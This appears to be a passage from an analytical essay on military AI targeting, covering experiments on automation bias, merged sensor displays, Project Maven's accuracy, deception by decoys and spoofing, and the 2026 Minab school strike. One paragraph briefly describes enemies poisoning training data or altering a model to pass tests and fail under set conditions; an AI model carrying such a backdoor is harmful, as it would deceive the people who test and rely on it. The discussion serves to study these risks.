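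### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting display

Shereshevsky cites *Black Box Warfare* (2026) as evidence against automation bias. Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech, and Michael Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, and the Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online in July. It is much closer to the real job than the West Point survey because the team reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

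The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a planned study of whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of doubts about AI's limits and about who answers for its mistakes. In simulated decisions, participants would assess intelligence about a target, some of it from an AI system and some from human analysts.

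Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a machine, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". According to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information closed the gap.

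This study is the best reason so far to doubt that soldiers defer to targeting software by instinct. Its sample of two thousand people is large for military research, and the screen they saw resembled the real one. They were also more cautious when more civilians were at risk, as one would hope, since an officer should want to be surer that the target is real if a strike will kill a family.

But officers can approve fewer strikes without judging them any better. In a hypothetical case, officers review 100 proposed targets, of which 70 are real and 30 are mistakes. When human analysts supply the intelligence, the officers approve 63 of the real targets and 18 of the mistakes. When an AI supplies it, they are more cautious about all the targets and approve 49 real ones and 14 mistakes.

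| Invented example | Human analysts | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets approved (of 70) | 63 | 49 |
| Mistakes approved (of 30) | 18 | 14 |
| Share of approved strikes that were mistakes | 22% | 22% |

Caution prevents four wrong strikes here, which is an important benefit, but each strike that goes ahead is as likely to be wrong as before. The officers have become more reluctant to strike but no better at telling a launcher from a drilling rig. To test whether officers' judgement had improved, the researchers would need scenarios with a correct answer, so that they could count strikes on real targets separately from mistakes.

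The same gap makes "aversion" a doubtful label, because a difference in approval rates alone doesn't show whether the officers are right to trust the software less. Their lower trust is calibrated if the software is less reliable than a good human analyst, but if it is more reliable, they are rejecting good intelligence.

Soldiers who prefer human analysts could still rubber-stamp a machine's advice. The experiment compares trust in software with trust in people, and a soldier could trust both too much. In the invented example, the officers approved nearly half of the machine's mistakes even though they showed a clear "aversion" to it.

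### More information on the screen

The second main result is that extra detail made people more willing to rely on the software. The abstract describes this as "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. That could be right, because an officer who sees why the system identified a truck as a launcher can check the reasons.

The same thing would happen if the details merely reassured people. In the truck example, showing the allied note beside the database record it copies would make almost anyone more confident. Details help judgement only if they raise approval for real targets and lower it for mistaken ones. A good test would include cases where the details reveal the error, such as a database record that is four years old, and count how many people notice.

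Shereshevsky's summary also doesn't make clear how the gap closed. Once they could see further information, participants may have trusted the software more or become more critical of the human analysts. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion, which suggests the first, but a fall in trust in human reports would be just as interesting, because some of the weaknesses in a fused picture come from people. The Patriot crews and the officers in Gaza couldn't see the weaknesses in the information they acted on.

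### Reluctant in an experiment, compliant in a war

Israeli personnel in an experiment were warier of software than of human analysts, but officers in Gaza reportedly approved names from Lavender in 20 seconds each.

Participants may have behaved better because researchers were watching. Anyone in a study of AI and targeting can guess that a quick "yes" looks bad, and the project began after press reports had made the subject notorious. Turning down an imaginary strike also has no consequences, whereas rejecting a real one might anger a superior who wants more targets or leave a militant free to attack.

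A better explanation may be that the experiment left people free to decide how much weight to give a recommendation, whereas the officers in Gaza were reportedly told to accept Lavender's classifications. Kahn and colleagues add in their conclusion that standing procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants will produce bad results even when no individual is biased. If this explanation is right, the two bodies of evidence are compatible, and the Israeli experiment supports the view that commanders' choices matter most.

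The Israeli and American results also differ. The cadets made almost no distinction between an AI and a human adviser, while the Israelis clearly did. The stakes probably explain some of this. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, even in the imagination, whereas the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike that might kill civilians. People may accept a machine's help in identifying things but still object to its influence on who is killed. If so, that is a little worrying for targeting, because identification usually comes before the decision to strike.

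### People who ignore the machine

Findings from Australian researchers suggest that people sometimes give no weight to the information an AI system shows them. Researchers usually assume that people give it at least some weight, and the other experiments can't easily detect cases where they don't. The Australian team put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they chose to do, whereas earlier work on AI and moral decisions had relied on surveys.

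Soldiers who distrust a machine's warning have weighed it and rejected it, even if their judgement was bad, whereas soldiers who ignore it never take it in. Both would appear in the West Point data as an unchanged answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people what they were thinking or track where they looked. A follow-up to the Australian pilot study sensibly asked open-ended questions immediately after a more tightly controlled choice experiment, though people can misremember what they checked, as Mosier's pilots did.

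These findings are too preliminary to show how often soldiers ignore software, but they give some reason to doubt that an on-screen warning will influence the person it is meant for.

### What the experiments leave out

Neither experiment asked anyone to notice something that had not been flagged, such as an unmarked clinic or the second truck down the road. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure missed alerts, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Israeli participants likewise responded to intelligence already in front of them. This is the most important omission, because the lesson that helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions did not reduce the number of events they missed. The soldiers' encouraging results all concern following wrong advice, which training seems able to reduce.

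Nobody in these experiments had months of experience with the system, either. Trust in a machine usually comes from using it. An analyst who has seen 500 correct labels in a row will look at the next one differently from a cadet who has seen five. Hawley's warning about vigilance concerns this situation, and a 12-minute survey can't test it. Long use could also make people less likely to follow wrong advice, if it teaches them where a system fails.

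The survey, which cadets took for course credit, also leaves out fatigue and danger. Both could push people towards accepting a recommendation, because checking takes effort and time. But danger might also make an experienced soldier more careful about what to believe. The survey results can't establish which effect is stronger.

Rank may also matter. West Point cadets will become second lieutenants, the most junior officers in the Army, and a young lieutenant reviewing a target may have a colonel waiting for the answer. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants, officers from other services, and people at mid-career or later. They also suggest experiments on whole teams. These would be especially useful because the person who confirms a label often isn't the person who approves the strike, and each may assume that the other has checked.

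### A trial that could settle more of it

A better test would use people who do this work, their usual display, and targets whose identity the organisers know. An army could run it on a training range. Some operators would work without AI, some would see the machine's label first, and others would have to record their own answer before the label appeared. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the low error rate at West Point came from the cadets or from making them answer first.

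The organisers would plant errors among the correct labels and leave some real targets unmarked. They would then count separately how often each operator abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, or missed a target because it was unmarked. Each count needs its own denominator, which would avoid the problem with the West Point figures. The group without AI would show how many of these errors people make anyway.

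To test for calibrated trust, the army could give operators one of two versions of the software with identical screens, half getting a version that is right 95 per cent of the time and half a version that is right 75 per cent of the time. Operators with calibrated trust should come to rely less on the less accurate version. If both groups relied on the software equally, they would be trusting the screen's appearance or the software's reputation.

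This need not be a large study. Each group would need about 175 wrong labels to give a four-in-five chance of telling an 8 per cent error rate from an 18 per cent one. If the software mislabels one target in 20, that means 3,500 targets per group, or 70 for each of 50 operators. The real number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, but the study would still take only a few days for operators who might review hundreds of targets in a war.

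The army would have to repeat the test after three and six months of ordinary use, and test some operators at the end of a long night shift. These tests couldn't reproduce the fear of being killed, or of killing the wrong person, but they could show whether the rate at which people follow wrong labels stays near the cadets' 8 per cent or rises towards the 65 per cent of Skitka's students. If the rate stayed low, including for targets the software had failed to mark, people who worry about displays would have to put much more of the blame on commanders. If it rose, a good result on a user's first day would be a poor reason to trust that user's approvals six months later.

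## How merged displays affect the checking of sensor and enemy-position reports

The cadets at West Point could check an AI's advice by looking at the aircraft again. Soldiers reading a command display can rarely do that, because the supposed launcher is many kilometres away and somebody else's sensor found it. They have to check the report instead. Armies had ways of checking reports long before software merged them. A merged display makes some of those checks much quicker but makes others easy to skip.

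### Checking a report by hand

Since the 1940s, intelligence staffs have graded reports with the Admiralty Code, which gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, quotes NATO's definitions of the letters. A means a "tried and trusted" source, B means a source that has been right before but leaves some doubt, and F means a source that nobody can judge yet. The US Army's manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* has its own version of the code. In the manual's table, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, a report gets the top number, 1, only when independent sources confirm it.

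A report graded B2 comes from a source with a good record and fits other reports, but nobody has independently confirmed it, as pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*. The allied note about the truck's yard might be a B2. The American database record could not raise it to B1, because the ally copied the note from that record.

Analysts don't always use the grades consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rate information with various combinations of a letter grade for the source's reliability and a number grade for the information's credibility. They asked for some ratings more than once. Participants' repeated ratings were most consistent when the two grades were roughly in line, and less consistent when one was high and the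 other low or when both were at the same extreme. Their trust in a report depended more on the letter than on the number. This is a little worrying because a reliable ally can pass on an out-of-date record in good faith.

Grading only helps a reader decide how much to trust a report. To learn more, the staff could send a different sensor. If cloud blocks a satellite's camera, for example, they might use a sensor that works through cloud, or ask whether a human source can get near the place. Citizendium's *Intelligence collection management* describes this as the job of a collection manager, who also has to tell the commander how much the available sensors can reveal. Some of these sources take a long time to produce results.

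Staff could also call the observer and ask what he or she saw. An observer whose sighting reached staff as a "launcher" might describe "a long truck with a net over it, about two kilometres away, at dusk". The observer may never have used the word "launcher"; a clerk could have added it when shortening the message.

The last check was to compare times and places. If one report puts the truck in the yard at 10:00 and another puts it 40 kilometres away at 10:15, the truck would have had to average 160 kilometres an hour. Either there are two trucks or one of the reports is wrong. This check needs no special equipment, but one person has to see both reports together.

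### What merging reports makes easier

Often nobody had both reports to compare. In 2011 Drew Cukor, who later ran Project Maven, helped American forces in Afghanistan start using Palantir's data software. The software combined records from different sources and showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Each raid presumably looked reasonable to its planners, who could not have asked why the earlier raids had not settled the matter unless they knew about them.

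A modern headquarters has too many data sources for people to make these comparisons by hand. Maven drew on 179 sources at US Central Command in 2024, which makes 15,931 pairs that could contradict each other. Software can check every pair and flag contradictions, such as a truck that appears to be in two places at once. It can also find things that people miss. Kraus writes that during a live American raid early in Maven's history, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

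Commanders now get new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with detections already marked, according to a speech by the Pentagon's AI chief that Croxton reports. An officer who doubts a week-old record of a building may therefore be able to get a new image of it before the strike.

The old methods sometimes failed badly too. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the drones' cameras had been using Maven's algorithms by then. Nobody can test that claim, but the strike is a good reason not to treat checking by hand as a gold standard.

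Whether merged displays lead to more checking depends partly on what armies do with the time they save. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds Maven's vision models, told Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models raised it again to 5,000. At 5,000 targets a day, a ten-minute call to an observer about each one would take 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 104 people. Armies don't need to call about every target, and many targets have no human observer, but at that volume most targets would have to go without a call.

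### How several reports become one symbol

The software has to work out whether two reports concern the same object before it can merge them. Suppose a drone locates a truck at one point and a radio intercept locates a transmitter 120 metres away. Each position has a typical error of 50 metres north to south and the same east to west. If the truck were the source of the signal, errors of that size would still put the two points at least 120 metres apart about a quarter of the time, so merging the reports would be reasonable.

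But the signal might have come from a military vehicle behind the next wall. The display would then show one truck that looks and transmits like a launcher, when there is actually a drilling rig and, 120 metres away, a radio. An analyst who checked either sensor report separately would find nothing wrong, because both would be accurate and the error would have arisen when the software joined them. On the Vincennes, a similar mix-up over track numbers may have attached a descending Navy jet's data to an airliner.

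Poor position data causes trouble even when the label is right. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that "you can detect all you want", but without a precise location, "you have a problem".

A merged display can also hide how old a report is. A launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 500 metres of its last reported position after one minute, an area of about 0.8 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. After ten minutes the radius is five kilometres and the area is almost 79 square kilometres. A symbol that stays the same size on the map doesn't show this hundredfold increase. Reports about buildings can also go out of date, because people change how they use them. The school that an American missile hit at Minab had stood inside a naval base's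 perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

Uncertainty can be lost in the same way, as it was when the truck's label changed from "possible launcher" to "launcher". Keeping the percentage on the map would help, but only if people know how to read it. They can treat the truck's score of 78 per cent as the chance that the label is right only if tests of the model in similar conditions found that labels with that score were right 78 per cent of the time.

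Armed forces seem to have given their people little guidance on this. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, describes "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, uncertainty, auditability". Pierson supports automated search, arguing that machines should do the first search of all imagery and that people should have to justify scanning it by hand. But Pierson also says that a model's output must hold up across different sensors, conditions and times before anyone uses it for targeting, which is much the same standard as a rating of 1 in the Admiralty Code.

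### One report counted twice

Suppose an officer is looking at a building in a district where 30 per cent of buildings are military. Two reports call it military. Each source is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the building is military or civilian. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such buildings.

| | Military buildings (of 300) | Civilian buildings (of 700) | Chance that the building is military |
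|---|---|---|---|
| One report says "military" | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Two independent reports both say "military" | 192 | 28 | 87% |
| One report and a copy of it say "military" | 240 | 140 | 63% |

As with the reports on the truck's yard, each independent report multiplies the odds by four, while a copy leaves them unchanged. Two independent reports therefore raise the odds from 3:7 to 12:7 and then to 48:7.

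A second independent source helps because it will often differ from the first when the first is wrong. Of the 140 civilian buildings that the first source misidentified, an independent second source would correctly identify 112 as civilian, while a copy of the first source would correctly identify none.

An officer who mistakes copies for independent reports will be far too confident. The copied reports mark 380 buildings as military. If the officer calculates that each has an 87 per cent chance of being military, the officer would expect about 48 to be civilian, but 140 are. A third copy would increase this overconfidence, because the officer would calculate 96 per cent from the same evidence.

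Often nobody knows whether the second report is a copy. If there is an even chance that it is, the right estimate is 72 per cent, which is closer to the figure for one report than for two. An officer who can't trace a report's source should therefore give it much less weight, even though it may be sound.

The same information can enter a merged display more than once even when everyone acts sensibly. Two analysts may watch the same drone video and each file a report. An ally may send American information back under its own name. Language models could create more duplicates if someone has one summarise a report and saves the summary as a new record. The summary would have new wording and a new date, so a search for identical text would miss it.

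It helps the officer to ask whether the second report could have come out differently if the first was wrong. A new picture of the building or a call to someone who lives nearby could have, but the allied note could not, however good the ally's intelligence service is.

### A drone feed that contradicts the map

A soldier sometimes has better evidence than headquarters. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Sergeant First Class Jerae Perez imagines a platoon leader looking at ATAK, a map application soldiers carry on phones and tablets. A live drone feed shows an empty line of trees, but the overlay from headquarters marks the same trees as a likely enemy position. Headquarters wants a report, and a unit with heavy weapons is waiting for permission to fire.

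Perez expects the platoon leader to hesitate, whereas automation bias would lead the leader to obey the map. Senior officers can watch the same feed and would see any mistake, so the leader waits for "the system or higher to agree". If headquarters is relying on the same overlay, its agreement adds no new evidence, and a leader who treats it as confirmation counts one report twice and loses time.

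The weight an empty feed deserves depends on what the drone could have seen. Suppose the overlay justifies a 70 per cent chance that enemy soldiers are under the trees. Suppose also that the camera would reveal soldiers there only 40 per cent of the time, and shows false signs of them 5 per cent of the time when nobody is there. An empty feed then lowers the chance to 60 per cent, so the platoon leader would be wrong to walk into the open. If the overlay had instead marked a truck in an open yard, which the camera would reveal 95 per cent of the time, an empty feed would lower the chance from 70 per cent to 11 per cent, with the other figures unchanged.

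The times of the reports may explain the conflict better than these percentages. If the overlay is six hours old, the enemy may have been there and left, so the reports could both be right.

Perez recommends exercises in which instructors feed leaders conflicting data and make them decide before the picture is clear. This seems sensible, since soldiers can't learn to resolve contradictions they never meet in training. Perez also argues that a quick decision that is roughly right is better than a perfect one that comes late. That may be good advice for moving a platoon under fire, but it is much less convincing when the decision is whether to shell a line of trees where a family may be sheltering, because a roughly right decision could kill them.

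The essay doesn't discuss who may correct the map. In American units, the intelligence staff usually maintains the enemy positions on the shared map. A platoon leader can report that the trees look empty, or add a marker, but the original symbol normally stays until someone at headquarters changes it. This makes sense because if every user could delete enemy symbols for everyone, one soldier with a poor camera angle could remove a real machine-gun post from the maps of units walking towards it.

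The drawback is delay. If a report takes two minutes to reach headquarters, waits ten minutes for an intelligence officer, and takes three more to appear on other screens, the correction arrives after 15 minutes. The jet in the truck example was 11 minutes away, so it would arrive first. A soldier who can see that a target is wrong therefore needs a way to halt the strike without first convincing others that the map is wrong. The legal duty to cancel an attack also applies before anyone has updated the symbol.

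A correction to a reported enemy position also has to reach every copy of the report. By the time headquarters removes the symbol from its display, the position may already be on a target list, in an ally's database and in an aircraft's computer. If the ally's system later sends the position back, the symbol may reappear and look like a new sighting.

### How often the machine's labels are right

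Many symbols on the map now start as labels from a vision model. The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent. York's article *NYT* (2024), for the Kyiv Independent, repeated these figures when summarising American reporting on Maven in Ukraine.

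Earlier figures for Maven's accuracy appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts it at about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building a week after the first combat trials began in 2017. But Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia.

Both could be true, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose there are 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. A model that finds 80 of the launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles will produce 80 correct detections and 99 false ones. Its accuracy is 80 per cent by the first definition and 45 per cent by the second. The 2024 figures seem to follow the first definition, so an analyst can't use them to judge how far to trust a yellow box.

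They do suggest how much the display leaves out. If Maven finds 60 tanks in 100 and people then check only its detections, they will confirm between 50 and 60, depending on whether the tanks that are hard for software to spot are also hard for people. People would find 84 if they looked at all the imagery, but nobody can do that. Analysts with time for a random 5 per cent of it would find about four.

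An empty patch of map is therefore weak evidence that a place is clear. If a field had a 30 per cent chance of containing a tank and Maven marked nothing there, the chance falls to about 15 per cent at the 60 per cent recognition rate. In snow, where the recognition rate is lower, it falls only to about 23 per cent.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure since. Vision models have improved a great deal, so the rates from 2024 are probably too low for the current software, at least in good conditions. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects apart "with high accuracy", while the numbers that officials give are mostly about volume and speed:

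- Analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.
- The delay in running images through the models fell by 80 per cent in a year, an official said in remarks that The Cipher Brief published.

Both could be true of a model that had become less accurate. The NGA does recognise the need for testing. In 2024 it announced a pilot programme for accrediting vision models that aims to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024).

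A single accuracy figure would not be enough anyway, because such algorithms are reliable only in conditions like those of their training, according to a collection of papers on autonomy from the Modern War Institute (2026). Targeting also requires finer distinctions than general intelligence work. Pierson notes that an analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a Russian T-72 or T-90. Enemies also modify their equipment, so an algorithm that could tell the two apart last year may no longer be able to. The most useful figure for soldiers would be the recent error rate for the type of object they are checking, in the terrain and weather they face.

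### Decoys, jamming and false positions

The errors described so far are accidental, but an enemy can also cause errors deliberately. A decoy is a dummy, such as an inflatable or wooden launcher, that looks real to a sensor. Decoys are dangerous to a fused picture because they can fool several sensors at once. Two cameras on different aircraft have different crews and reporting chains, so their reports look independent. But if both photograph the same dummy, both reports will be wrong, and an officer who calculates 87 per cent by treating them as independent makes the same mistake as with the copied record.

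Checking with a different kind of sensor helps, since a dummy launcher that looks right may not give off the right heat or radio signals. A careful enemy will try to fake those too, but the activity around a real launcher over several days, such as fuel deliveries and crew changes, is harder to fake. So an analyst who looks back through a week of images may learn more than one who adds a third image from the same morning. Maven's ability to search old imagery quickly would help with this.

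Jamming drowns out signals with noise, which can leave outdated information on a map. If a friendly unit's position reports stop getting through, its symbol may stay where it last was while the unit moves on. The map could then show an officer an empty hillside where friendly soldiers are standing. A missing reply can also mislead, as it did the Patriot crew when the Tornado's transponder didn't answer.

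Spoofing is the sending of false position signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong location. If ten vehicles rely on the same false satellite signal, all ten may report positions that are wrong in the same direction, so their reports will agree with each other. To catch the error, someone has to compare the reports with a source that doesn't use the satellite signal, such as a visible landmark or a soldier with a paper map.

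Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an enemy could tamper with the AI model itself, a risk that older systems didn't have. Corrupted training data could cause subtle errors that are hard to find later. Someone might also alter a model so that it works normally in tests and fails only under particular conditions. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, but their memo gives no example from a war. For now, decoys and stale data seem more likely problems because neither requires access to the software.

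Perez points out that a little ambiguity in the display may be enough to help an enemy, even if nothing on it is wrong, since leaders who stop trusting it will ask for more confirmation and slow down. Teaching soldiers to be suspicious of every symbol would cause some of the same delay, so armies would do better to teach them which kinds of report are easy to fake.

### How to tell whether checking has declined

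There is little public evidence on how merged displays affect checking. According to Kraus, one officer described approving Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Both accounts are reasons to investigate, but neither gives a rate of checking, and measuring a decline would also require an earlier rate.

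Armed forces may hold the records needed to work out how often people check sensor and enemy-position reports. For every 100 proposed targets, they could count how often someone asked for another sensor, opened the original report, called an observer or corrected the map. They could then compare those figures with the figures for similar targets from before Maven was introduced. They would have to match the targets carefully, because a fixed radar site needs different checks from a moving truck.

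These counts should be paired with a measure of errors, because they don't reliably show how carefully people check. Analysts may make fewer calls because the display already shows what they would have asked about, not because they have become careless. Clicks on source reports may rise because people open them without reading. To measure errors, investigators could take a random sample of past targets, trace every supporting report to its origin, and count how many targets that seemed to have two sources had only one. The sample should include targets that officers rejected and strikes that nobody complained about, since looking only at known disasters would make checking seem worse than it is.

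An experiment could isolate the effect of the display. Officers would judge the building from the worked example, some using the original reports on paper and others using a merged display. In half the cases the two reports would be independent, and in the other half one would be a copy of the other, with clues to the copying available to anyone who looked. Officers who checked should answer close to 87 per cent in the independent cases and 63 per cent in the copied ones. If the paper group told the cases apart and the display group answered about 87 per cent every time, the display would be weakening the check. Merging might instead make the shared origin easier to spot, and if the display group did better, critics of merged displays would have to revise their view.

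## The Minab school strike and the checks that failed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target.

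The Minab school was easier to identify than a truck under netting, which is hard to recognise even for someone who looks carefully. The building had a playground and blue and pink walls, and it had looked like a school for years. Several people had a chance to check it before the strike, and at least one of them identified it correctly.

### The death toll

After bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, school staff phoned parents to come and collect their children, according to a reconstruction by AP. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit, at some time between 11:16 and 11:30 in most of the accounts that Airwars (2026) collected. Published tolls differ:

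| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | "Most" |
| Iranian state media, best-known figure | 168 | Reports disagree |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, plus an unborn child |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The prosecutor's figure, which replaced the earlier 168, also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

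Some reports use 168 for children alone. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. But in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), the UN's human rights chief used 168 for pupils, teachers, staff and others together. The prosecutor's and Airwars' totals are the most reliable because both come from lists of names and they differ by only one.

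### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images are the firmest evidence about the site because outsiders can check them. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) found that a wall had separated the school building from the base since 2015, that the building had its own entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible by 2017. The New York Times also saw that the watchtowers were gone and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt.

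Nearly everything known about the databases comes from unnamed officials. The DIA's target database contains thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. One of the newspaper's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, while later reports call it a naval facility.

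The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings. The main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors were already criticising the system in 2020. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. A US official gave AP a similar account, adding that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

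In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 Democrats cited press reports that staff had reviewed the site several times in later years without updating the database. One of them, Kaine (2026), complained in a separate letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

Nobody has said publicly what those reviews involved. Suppose there were four, and each reviewer had an even chance of noticing the school in a fresh image. The error would then have survived all four only about 6 per cent of the time. If each reviewer instead just confirmed the existing entry, the later reviews added no new evidence. They may also have done harm, because an entry that has passed four reviews looks more reliable than an unreviewed one.

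The age of the images doesn't fully explain the mistake either. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall, entrances and play area were already there. If that date is right, even the old imagery showed a school, and somebody either didn't examine it or trusted the label more than the picture.

### The warnings before the strike

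A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. Because an old database entry does no harm until planners use it, the checks in the last weeks before the war mattered a great deal.

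Several checks should have preceded the strike. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People also normally review the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional process that tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether it ordered the optional vetting.

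In July CNN reported that the platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The officers approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

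The Pentagon has not confirmed this account, but it fits earlier reporting. In March, three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. The reported warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and none identified the building as a school. A general warning about a long list is easier to dismiss than a specific one about children.

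Still, planners could have acted on the warnings, because they had weeks to do so. At 20 minutes per target, ten analysts could have compared all 1,000 or so first-day targets with recent images in a little over three ten-hour days. The analysts were busy because planners were adding hundreds of other locations in those weeks, but postponing the old entries would have given them more time.

A check for protected sites may not have helped. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the No Strike List was known to be out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. No report establishes whether the school was on the list.

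A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, though a sensitive target can go to someone more senior. The public still doesn't know who approved the Minab strike, or whether that person saw the date of the intelligence.

The answer could have legal consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the strike broke the duty to verify targets and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". A violation is a war crime, it added, if committed deliberately or recklessly. An officer who never learned that the data was old may have been careless, but one who read a warning and overrode it is much closer to recklessness. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the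 Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### What the government has acknowledged

As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had said only that the attack on the school "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base, and had not officially admitted harming civilians. President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," but when reporters asked again he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake could have led to the strike, but also suggested that images of US missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

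Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised in May that the findings would be public once the investigation was complete. A general from outside his command had already submitted a report in April. In a more candid account than any the government has given on the record, a US official told CNN that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps".

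On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be released after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. By early December there was still no sign of a release. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month.

The secrecy may also have left other bad entries uncorrected. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Those findings could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. The official who spoke to CNN said the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review and the two could not run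 at the same time, but another source said they could have.

### Was AI to blame?

In March, most accounts did not blame AI for the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and attributed it to a common kind of human error in wartime. Albergotti, writing for Semafor, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign. Human analysts had built the target list over decades and had either missed the changes at the school or failed to enter them in the database.

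Later reports gave a different account. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's own investigation, published in September. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings told Bloomberg of outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to Crust News, Bloomberg went further in October, saying the report found an "overreliance on AI".

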